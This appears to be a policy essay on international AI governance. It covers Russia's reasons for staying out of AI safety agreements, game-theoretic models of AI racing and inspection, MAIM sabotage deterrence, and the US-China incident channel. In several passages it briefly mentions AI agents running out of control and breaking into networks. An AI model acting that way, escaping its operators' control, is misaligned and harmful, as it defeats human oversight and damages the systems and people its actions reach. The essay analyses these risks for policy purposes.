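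Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after any attack. If enough Russian warheads would survive to hit back, even a rival with far better AI cannot invade or coerce Russia. Russia can then accept a lead in AI that would alarm a country without nuclear weapons, and it has little to gain from bargaining over that lead. A government that believed this would worry little about American and Chinese models but react strongly to anything that threatened its missiles.

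AI might threaten Russia's nuclear deterrent. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter from the Moscow think tank PIR Center, describes how AI can both strengthen and weaken deterrence. It can make nuclear communications and early warning more reliable, so an attacker can be surer of retaliation. But it can also help an attacker find nuclear forces and destroy missiles before launch, and help interceptors tell real warheads from decoys. According to the chapter, the destabilising effects will outweigh the stabilising ones unless the major powers talk to one another. If so, Russia cannot simply rely on its deterrent to offset a rival's lead in AI, because that lead could weaken the deterrent.

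Russia already has reason to worry about threats from cheaper weapons. Ukrainian drones have repeatedly attacked its heavy bombers, air bases and early-warning radars, as PIR Center notes. A European Leadership Network review of Russian writing also found concern that AI-enabled drones could target nuclear forces or their command infrastructure.

That review warns against speaking of a single Russian view. Military authors write about early warning and the management of nuclear forces, mostly in military journals, while scholars of international relations write about strategic stability and arms control in their own journals. The two groups overlap only occasionally, and the review found that Russians lack a common vocabulary for the subject even among themselves. A diplomat who opposes a UN text on AI in nuclear command may therefore know little about the military's plans.

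Russia's military plans are unclear from outside. Defense One (2021) reported on a research paper that suggested Russia might try to bring AI into nuclear command and control. This would appeal to a state that fears a surprise attack, since a faster system makes retaliation more certain. However, the paper's suggestion was a forecast and is now five years old.

Russia's diplomacy suggests fear at least as much as trust in its nuclear weapons. A government that felt entirely safe behind its warheads would have little use for talks on strategic stability, yet Russia joined the three-way nuclear dialogue in November 2026. It has also long proposed what it calls a "security equation", under which such talks would cover every weapon, nuclear or not, offensive or defensive, that can perform a strategic task. That would clearly include AI-guided drones that threaten bombers. Moscow may prefer to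 deal with the most dangerous uses of AI as part of the nuclear balance, where it is an equal, and see no need for a separate agreement on AI, a field in which it is weaker. Ryabkov's remark is weak evidence that Russia feels safe, since an arms control official could hardly have told a Moscow audience otherwise.

### Cooperation as something to trade

A state can also hold back from an agreement it has little objection to, in the hope that others will offer concessions for its consent. Russia has a record of this in nuclear arms control. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START and linked its resumption both to Western policy on Ukraine and to the British and French arsenals.

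In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but only if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the balance of deterrence. PIR Center identifies American missile defence as the main concern. The next month Putin described a wider agenda that included medium-range missiles, tactical nuclear weapons, attack submarines and the arsenals of all nuclear states. Each item is a real military concern that also gives Russia something to ask for when the other side wants limits on long-range missiles. Some Russian experts also accept that arms talks are linked to the war in Ukraine. Alexei Arbatov, an arms control specialist, said at Ryabkov's conference that talks with Washington on strategic stability should resume after the fighting ends.

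If Russia treated AI the same way, it would say what it wanted in return, and its offers would change with progress in the talks on Ukraine. There is little evidence of this. Alimov's list of priorities included opposition to "unilateral restrictions", the usual Russian term for sanctions, but he offered nothing in return for lifting them. His July offer to share Russian expertise apparently came without conditions too, according to TASS's *Russia ready to share scientific, energy potential for AI development*.

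Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for investment, comes closer to linking the subjects. At Sberbank's conference in November 2026, he said that Chinese "and even American colleagues" were interested in joint projects, including data centres. Russia, Ukraine and the United States had resumed their three-way talks that month after a nine-month gap, according to Defence24. American participation in a Russian data centre would almost certainly require some sanctions relief. But Dmitriev was promoting an investment and did not tie it to cooperation on safety.

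Russia might also want recognition, but it seems able to get that more easily in other ways than by cooperating on AI. Trump has said that Russia's expulsion from the G8 deeply offended Putin and that he would like to see Putin at the G20 summit in Florida, the Ukrainian agency UNIAN reported. In October the Kremlin was still calling a meeting of Putin, Trump and Xi hypothetical, according to the Russian broadcaster TVC. A month later Putin stood beside the other two, having conceded nothing on AI. He has little reason to offer AI cooperation in exchange for recognition that Washington is giving him anyway.

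Russia also has less bargaining power over AI than in nuclear arms control. The United States needs Russian consent to any limit on Russian missiles, but it can discuss frontier models with China without Russia. Russia's veto in Geneva gives it more leverage, but it has used the veto to weaken the text and has not publicly said what it would accept in return for lifting it. A private offer might leave no public trace, so the lack of a public one is only weak evidence that Russia has made no offer.

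### A different list of dangers

Governments sign safety agreements about dangers they believe in, and Putin's speech of 26 November 2026 gives a good idea of which ones concern him. He warned that someone abroad could press a "button" and make everything stop working, or could covertly turn software against Russia. Kommersant reported that he recalled how foreign partners "simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position. He also warned that a model with foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. He worried about banks lending to AI projects that may never pay off, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026).

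Foreign suppliers can cut off technology that Russia relies on. Russian troops had come to depend on illicit access to Starlink, the American satellite network, for communications and drone operations at the front. SpaceX cut off that access in February 2026, as CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* recounts. The cutoff gave Russian officials reason to see foreign technology as dangerous, even if they don't worry about rogue AI.

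Domestic policy reflects the same concerns. Under the draft AI law, developers of "sovereign" and "trusted" systems would have to build, train and run them in Russia, the security services would help certify them, and "traditional values" would become a principle of regulation. CSIS reads the draft as treating AI partly as a tool of political control. In February 2026, Putin set up a small AI commission whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. People in those posts will tend to ask who controls an AI system somewhat more often than they ask whether anyone can control it.

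Some Russian writers play down the risk of losing control of AI. Pomozova and Litvak count the idea of an AI that subjugates or eliminates humanity among "the most catastrophic speculations". When the heads of American AI labs warned of catastrophe in September 2026, Kommersant reported that some observers thought the companies only wanted to avoid lawsuits.

But scepticism alone is not a sufficient reason to stay out. In the same report, Trump flatly rejects the warnings, yet his administration was setting up a dialogue with China on this kind of risk that week. A government that doubts AI will destroy the world can still want a phone call when a rival's agents break into its networks.

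Russian leaders also pay attention to AI accidents. In the November speech Putin said that AI can multiply people's mistakes as well as their abilities, and that specialists were calling October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in AI-driven cyberattacks. He called for rules on what AI agents may not do without human supervision and for insurance against their errors, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow*. Pomozova and Litvak write that nobody can guarantee that a military AI will obey its commanders until researchers solve the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its outputs. There is some Russian concern about losing control of AI, though it seems to stop well short of human extinction.

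The larger obstacle may be who tests the models. Putin said twice in the speech that Russia must itself set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its models. Thorough testing reveals what a model can do and where it fails, and an official who fears covert foreign interference will not want foreigners to know this. If so, Russia could accept warnings about attacks and promises not to cut off supplies, but would refuse outside inspection even for dangers it takes seriously. The cybersecurity treaty it favours is built around national sovereignty, which fits this explanation well.

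### Missing invitations

The simplest explanation is that Russia has been excluded. Western governments cut many contacts with it after the invasion of 2022, and the Dutch hosts did not invite it to the first REAIM summit a year later. If exclusion were the main cause, Russia would take part in forums open to it, and it often does. It attends UN meetings and has held consultations with China in Moscow on military AI, which covered cooperation in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow and Beijing discuss military applications of AI*.

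The war does not explain every missing invitation. In September 2026 the Russian historian Andrei Sidorov told Vesti that the United States and China were talking only to each other because they lead in AI. He regretted this and thought Russia should take part. His explanation is persuasive because Britain, France and India are not part of that dialogue either. Two months later, the United States also held talks with Russia on nuclear weapons, a field in which Russia is one of the leaders. The Trump administration seems to choose its negotiating partners more for their capabilities than for their conduct in Ukraine.

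Exclusion also fails to explain what Russia does when it does take part. It voted against texts in the Assembly, where it has an equal vote, and in Geneva it tried to keep others out. At most, being left out early made matters worse, since a government has less reason to defend principles it did not help draft. The hosts of the next REAIM summit could test the exclusion explanation by inviting Russia. A refusal would be strong evidence against it, while an acceptance would be weaker evidence for it, because attending a conference takes little effort and binds nobody.

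### What would bring Russia in

Each reason for staying out would require a very different offer. An invitation would not address the army's use of drones, and a delay until after the war would not reassure an official who fears foreign inspectors.

| If this is the main reason | Offer that should bring Russia in | Response that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a frozen ranking | A cap on only the most powerful models, with continued access to chips and open-weight models | Russia refuses terms that would let it catch up |
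| Military gains in Ukraine | Rules on autonomous weapons that take effect after a ceasefire and bind Ukraine and NATO members too | Russia still refuses once the fighting has ended |
| Trust in the deterrent | Probably none on AI alone. If fear for the deterrent is stronger, a pledge not to direct AI-enabled attacks at nuclear forces, their command or early warning | Full trust: Russia seeks such a pledge. Fear: Russia turns it down |
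| Cooperation held back for trade | Sanctions relief or a seat at a summit, in return for named steps on AI | Russia rejects a generous price, or cooperates without one |
| Different dangers | Warnings of cyberattacks and guarantees of supply, with each state testing its own models | Russia refuses even without foreign inspectors |
| Missing invitations | A place in the drafting from the start | Russia declines, or attends and blocks the text |

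On present evidence, several of these reasons are hard to tell apart. Fear for Russia's rank and fear of dependence both lead officials to demand access to technology and to praise sovereign AI. Russia's response to a cap on frontier models that left chip sanctions in place would help to separate them, because the cap would improve Russia's relative position without making it less dependent.

The Assembly held its votes of 2023 and 2025 while Russia was fighting its full-scale war, so it is hard to tell whether Russia's position reflected the army's needs or a settled dislike of limits on its weapons. A ceasefire would make it easier to tell, though not immediately, because the generals would want to keep weapons that had worked.

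Moscow puts nuclear questions first and attaches conditions to them, both because it is concerned about its deterrent and because it habitually bargains. Russia has not been invited to join the US-China dialogue, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is indifferent or would take part if asked.

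## The case that rivalry rules out restraint

Russia's reasons for staying out would matter much less if the United States and China could not restrain themselves either, as pessimists believe. They argue that both governments could prefer slower and safer AI development and still race, because neither can safely rely on the other.

Supporters of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) expect it to give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate every other state. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which sets out this argument before criticizing it, defines AGI as a system at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. A government that believes the argument will see coming second as a threat to its survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 forecast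 reportedly found influential readers in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

A large prize does not by itself rule out a bargain, but nobody can read a rival's intentions with confidence, and a new leader can reverse them. Much AI work is software running in ordinary-looking data centres, so a state might break an agreement and finish the work before anyone noticed. No court or police force can compel a great power to comply, which leaves the cheated state with one main remedy, to start racing again.

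### Suspicion and temptation

Two simple games help separate these problems. In both, two states choose at the same time whether to restrain their AI development or race. The numbers are one state's payoffs, and higher is better.

| Outcome for this state | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | 0 |

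The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or chase hares separately. A state that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race, since mutual restraint is worth 4 to it and racing alone is worth 3. But a state that holds back alone gets 0, and if both race, each gets 2. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p must exceed 2/3. This is a security dilemma, because two governments that each put the chance of the other's restraint at 60 per cent will both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint.

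The prisoner's dilemma changes only one payoff, making racing alone worth 5. Racing now yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever the value of p. Reassurance no longer helps, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. Both states race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by showing restraint.

If a state would be better off winning the race alone than under mutual restraint, trust is not enough and an agreement needs some way of catching cheats.

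### What it takes to deter a cheat

Suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a state that cheats, and both states go back to racing if it is caught. The cheating state gets a payoff of 5 if it escapes detection and 2 if it doesn't, for an average of 5 − 3d. Keeping the agreement gives it 4. Cheating no longer brings a gain once d reaches 1/3, so inspectors could miss two violations out of three and still deter them.

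However, the threshold rises with the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff is 10, d has to reach 3/4, and if it is 20, d has to reach 8/9. The more decisive a government thinks victory would be, the closer inspection has to come to catching every violation. Inspectors also have to find the violation before the cheating side has won.

Someone must also act on what the inspectors find. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues in an occasional paper that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If inspectors caught half of all violations and the injured state responded to half of those, d would effectively be 1/4, too low even for the smallest prize considered here. But the paper is about arms control in general, and a government that feared losing everything in an AI race would probably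 respond faster than one worried about a few extra missiles.

Inspectors who look closely enough to catch a cheat will also see other things that the host wants to keep secret. Let the loss from this exposure be kd, which grows with the quality of inspection and reaches k when detection is certain. A cheat exposes the same secrets as an honest state, so deterrence still requires d to be at least 1/3. But joining the agreement is now worth only 4 − kd, while racing without one is worth 2, so no state will join unless kd is at most 2.

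If k is 3, any d between 1/3 and 2/3 meets both conditions. If k is 6, only d = 1/3 does. If k is above 6, no agreement is possible, because any inspection good enough to deter cheating exposes secrets whose loss outweighs the benefit of the agreement. Both states would still prefer mutual restraint if it didn't require inspections. A bigger prize narrows the range. If racing alone is worth 10, agreement becomes impossible once k exceeds about 2.7.

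### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, develop a fuller model of the same conflict. They ask why states spend so much on weapons, about 2.2 per cent of world output in 2016, when rivals could both save money by reaching the same political settlement without arming. The usual answer is fear of cheating, but they consider it insufficient because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect. If openness brought no military disadvantage, their model would always allow an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspection game gives the same result when k is zero, since inspectors can then raise d as far as they need to.

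An agreement in Coe and Vaynman's model has to satisfy two conditions. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement). In the simpler game, lost secrets only leave the host worse off. Coe and Vaynman focus on what the inspector does with them. A state that has learned where a base is weak may attack it or build a weapon to defeat it. The host foresees this and limits access, so the other side cannot be sure the host is complying. They find similar results when both states can arm.

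States can avoid the conflict if satellites and spies see enough from outside. Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be hardest when the weapon is small, quick to build, similar to civilian goods or kept near other secrets.

The treaties between the world wars fit this pattern. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards, and the British Admiralty saw no need for inspectors to count ships or measure guns. Aircraft were different because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as they had in defeated Germany, but in 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspections might expose British war stocks that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Britain also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to protect it. The powers never agreed on limits for air or land forces.

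In Iraq the same conflict contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate the concealment without learning how he was protected. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

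The Cold War evidence is more encouraging. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze of strategic weapons in 1964 but succeeded in the later SALT I talks, after satellites improved. The INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles, required inspectors because mobile launchers could evade satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It then proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence.

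The INF case shows that k in the inspection game is not fixed. Engineers lowered it by designing a less revealing inspection, and politicians by reconsidering which secrets mattered. This counts against the claim that rivalry always rules out restraint.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries. This doesn't show that fear of inspection caused that share of arming. The pattern is more convincing because the settings involve very different periods and weapons, but three settings cannot establish how often the trade-off is decisive. Iraq is also an extreme case, since few governments negotiate with inspectors while the other side is organising a coup.

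AI looks more like interwar aviation than like battleships. The same chips can serve online shops and armies. Data centres are large and easy to find, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, but inspectors can learn little from outside about what the computers are doing. An inspector inside might learn about algorithms, customers or military projects, and might get closer to the model's weights, which a thief would need to copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, while only the top level would stop a determined state. A government with so little confidence in its laboratories' defences will not readily let a rival's inspectors in, unless new technology allows inspections that reveal much less.

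American experience with export controls also suggests that violations are hard to detect. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that computing power rented abroad by Chinese companies may supply a quarter of China's AI capacity by the end of 2026. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers had trained their latest models on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. This is one person's claim on social media, but Washington cannot easily settle whether it is true, even with legal power over the chips' suppliers. A treaty partner without that power would know less.

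### How a race erodes safety

States can also race while taking some precautions, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many they would take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at zero.

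The model also includes a parameter for how much a team minds a rival winning, called enmity (e). At e = 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that trims its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning is worth more when enmity (e) is high. With n teams, the cut also adds danger in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if μ is at least en.

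When two teams race at full enmity with μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 1/2 and the race ends in disaster half the time. If the enmity is halved, both take full precautions. With five teams at full enmity, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table shows this chance when μ = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

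| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know each other's capabilities. The strongest team then needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams, so a leader with a close rival takes almost no precautions, while one with a long lead can be careful. Teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities have no incentive to respond to a particular competitor.

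There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners on safety. When capability counts for little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or e for real governments. The model also leaves out negotiation, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge projects or agree to leave the dangerous equilibrium. Their result still implies that if the United States and China told each other how capable their AI models were without agreeing on limits, both might become less careful. The paper's model does not cover sharing methods of testing for danger, which the two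 governments have said they will do.

### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump has made much the same argument as the pessimists, but as someone who expects to win. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead over China of at least a year and accused Beijing of wanting to stop American progress. He gave the lead as his reason for sharing little: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

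Two months later, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that he has repeatedly argued international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

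Trump's refusals fit the prisoner's dilemma fairly well. A president who sees victory as the best available outcome, and thinks he is winning, has no reason to accept mutual restraint. The refusals fit Armstrong and colleagues' racing model less well, because in that model the United States could give up part of its lead for safety if that lead really were a year or more. Trump may doubt that the lead is so secure, or he may think the danger is small.

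The chip controls of November 2026 follow the same logic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that a state which decides to race will avoid slowing itself and try to slow its competitors, and the United States is trying to slow its competitors with the new rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the restriction also covers Russian companies, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though some American companies are exempt.

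The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, but the timing may have explanations other than rivalry. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings, which suggests a bargaining tactic. It also notes that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Whatever the motive, Chinese companies lose computing power they were using to train models.

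A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that American safety talks have the same purpose. China could fear a frozen ranking, as Russia might, and tests that compare models would show Washington how far behind China is. In July, Xi made a broader public complaint, saying that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warning that unequal access could create new historical injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In these remarks he did not name the United States or accuse it of using safety as a pretext, though the chip rule makes that accusation easier to believe.

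Each side can thus read the other's caution as a manoeuvre. Trump sees a Chinese call for controls as an attempt to catch up. Xi also asked in the summer for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI under human control, and Washington cannot easily tell how much of this reflects real concern. In the stag hunt, such doubts alone would push p below 2/3. The two governments have nevertheless agreed on a few measures, though none limits how fast either may develop AI.

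### If the winner can lose too

The main reply to the pessimists is that they have the payoffs wrong. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept many of the racers' assumptions but still conclude that racing is against a state's own interests. They change the prisoner's dilemma in three steps, using numbers only to show how a state ranks the outcomes.

| Assumption | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
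|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is far more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A mutual race is less valuable because speed leaves less time to make each generation of AI safe. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study a system before a more capable one replaces it. Even a perfectly obedient AI would leave other dangers, such as a small group using it to seize power or a rival starting a war to prevent its completion. Governments have to deal with these dangers partly through laws and negotiations, which AI cannot speed up very much.

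The advantage from winning the race may also be smaller than the competitors expect. A lead of one generation might not let the leader dominate anybody, and a rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The weak security that makes inspections risky also makes a lead hard to keep.

After these two changes a state still has no reason to restrain itself, because racing is as good as restraint if the rival restrains and better if it does not (third row). The final step raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which turns the game into a stag hunt. Restraint is then the better choice if the chance that the rival restrains exceeds 1/3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the increase by arguing that cooperation and deterrence limit the risks of AI, and that cooperation may make war less likely. A pessimist can object that they count the benefits of a working agreement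 but leave out the secrets that states would have to expose to get one.

The reply is more persuasive if a state that races alone is likely to suffer the catastrophe too. In the earlier game, racing alone is worth 5. If the lone racer loses everything with probability q, that value falls to 5(1 − q), which is less than the value of mutual restraint once q exceeds 1/5. When q is 2/5, racing alone is worth 3, and the prisoner's dilemma has become the stag hunt. States in that position still need to trust each other, but they no longer want to cheat a partner who keeps the agreement.

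So the disagreement is partly about the size of q. Trump has described AI as almost completely good, which suggests that he puts q well below 1/5. The July attack on Hugging Face does not settle how large q is, because a break-in at one firm is far less serious than losing everything, and officials can draw very different conclusions from it.

Shared danger is also a weaker motive for restraint than it appears. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is equally bad for every team, yet the teams still cut their precautions, because each further cut adds only a small risk and improves a team's chance of beating its rivals. A government will hold back only if it believes that its own racing makes catastrophe considerably more likely, which is hard to believe if it expects a rival to build the same system a year later.

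Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that races out of fear may cause the race it feared. In 2025 they also denied that an AGI race was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. Trump's statements since then make this claim harder to defend with respect to American intentions. It may still be true of China, because one study they cite found no support in Chinese rhetoric or investment for the view that Beijing was pursuing such a race. If Washington is racing and Beijing is not, Washington has misjudged p, and a credible signal from China that it isn't racing could be very valuable.

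### Deterrence instead of agreement

States that cannot agree might still deter each other with threats. In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this form of deterrence under the name mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, no state would try to build superintelligent AI because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, through physical attacks such as missile strikes on data centres.

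MAIM appeals to pessimists about cooperation because it doesn't require states to sign a treaty, admit inspectors or trust a rival's promises. Each state enforces the limit itself. MAIM would also allow more time for safety research. The threat resembles nuclear deterrence, under which states have avoided nuclear war while remaining rivals.

But rivals have to detect the forbidden project, and their sabotage then has to work. If spies find half of such projects and attacks stop half of those found, a project has a 1/4 chance of being stopped, which is below the 1/3 needed to deter cheating in the inspection game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that cyberattacks have so far rarely done severe, precisely targeted damage, even between states at war. Laboratories could also use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, rivals would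 have only missiles left, and a state that misidentified a data centre and fired one could start a nuclear crisis.

A clear line is also harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI improves gradually through better chips and algorithms, whereas a missile launch is a distinct event. For deterrence to work, everyone has to know roughly which step would provoke an attack and believe that the others know it too. As methods become more efficient, a developer will need less computing power in one place to cross the line, which leaves fewer obvious targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect MAIM to delay advanced AI at best. They add that a state under such threats might train its systems to gain power over its enemies, which could make those systems harder to control.

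They do not reject deterrence outright, because an uncontrolled race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater. Other critics are more doubtful. Wildeford and Delaney set out their objections in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), and Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence.

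Accidents like the one in July would be especially dangerous under MAIM, because governments that expected sabotage would be quicker to mistake an intrusion by runaway agents for sabotage and retaliate. They would need a reliable way to explain themselves to each other, so even a policy designed to do without agreements would work better with an incident channel.

Russia would play a larger part in such a system than it does in the US-China dialogue. A state does not need a frontier model to break into a data centre's network or damage its power supply. Moscow could threaten American and Chinese projects without joining any agreement on AI, and Washington and Beijing would have to consider how Russian officials might interpret a new training run.

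## The case for limited agreements between rivals

People who favour limited agreements concede much of the pessimists' case. They expect the United States and China to go on competing, hiding their best work and refusing inspectors. But they argue that part of the danger comes from accidents and from governments misreading them, and that rivals can reduce that part by explaining their accidents, without capping what anyone may build.

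Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that one country's AI system accidentally causes serious damage in another. If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that the victim mistakes the damage for an attack and retaliates. The yearly risk of retaliation over an accident is then 2 per cent. If a channel for communicating about incidents halves the chance of such a mistake, the risk falls to 1 per cent, and neither country would have to train a smaller model or let anyone into its data centres.

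Such a channel also needs little enforcement, because neither government gains much by leaving it unstaffed. If a laboratory in one country loses control of an AI agent that threatens the other, the first government wants its explanation to be believed, and the second wants the warning. Each government also chooses what to disclose, so it reveals far fewer secrets than it would under inspection.

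The channel does not lower the 10 per cent accident rate, though. If developers grew careless because their government could always explain an accident, and accidents became twice as likely, the whole gain would disappear. Lowering the rate requires safer systems, so advocates also want rivals to exchange some of their safety research.

Scott Bessent made a version of this case on 10 November 2026, a week before he left for China. He said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and in the same speech warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, The Straits Times reported. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, thinks the United States is trying to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*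 (2026).

Limited agreements suit a leader who thinks he is winning. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If he is right, Trump's belief that America is ahead makes him willing to talk, even though it also makes him refuse a cap.

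### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which was relaying Chinese radio, they exchanged views on technological risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. China also said it was ready to work with the United States and others on global standards. The account lists no commitment by either side, and more than two years passed before the next official session.

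In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define what counts as making that decision, so a president who ordered a launch because software wrongly reported incoming missiles would still comply with the wording. They also gave neither side a way to check whether the other was complying.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and set up a Board of Trade. There is little public record of what the meeting achieved on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the combined results of the May and September summits, without attributing it to either one.

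In September, officials held the first session of the new AI dialogue during trade consultations in the United States. At the summit in Washington, the two presidents agreed on the incident channel and on another exchange by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News reported. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that the channel's value depends on whether the text defines an incident and on who staffs each end. He suggested a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possible incidents. By mid-November, the governments had not published a definition, said who would staff the channel or explained what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

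Chinese negotiators seem to have noticed the same gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), drew on people involved in the talks to set out an agenda for November. The two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how fast, what information to share and what should follow if a government fails to report. The commentary argues that governments need these reports to build a record of cases, from which they can learn how the risks develop.

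Agreeing on the definitions may be difficult. The commentary mentions both runaway models and deepfakes that damage public trust. An older essay from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, notes that Chinese thinking on AI safety includes social stability, which democratic governments do not treat as part of the subject. American officials will want a call about an AI agent out of control in a hospital network, for example, but not about a satirical video of Xi.

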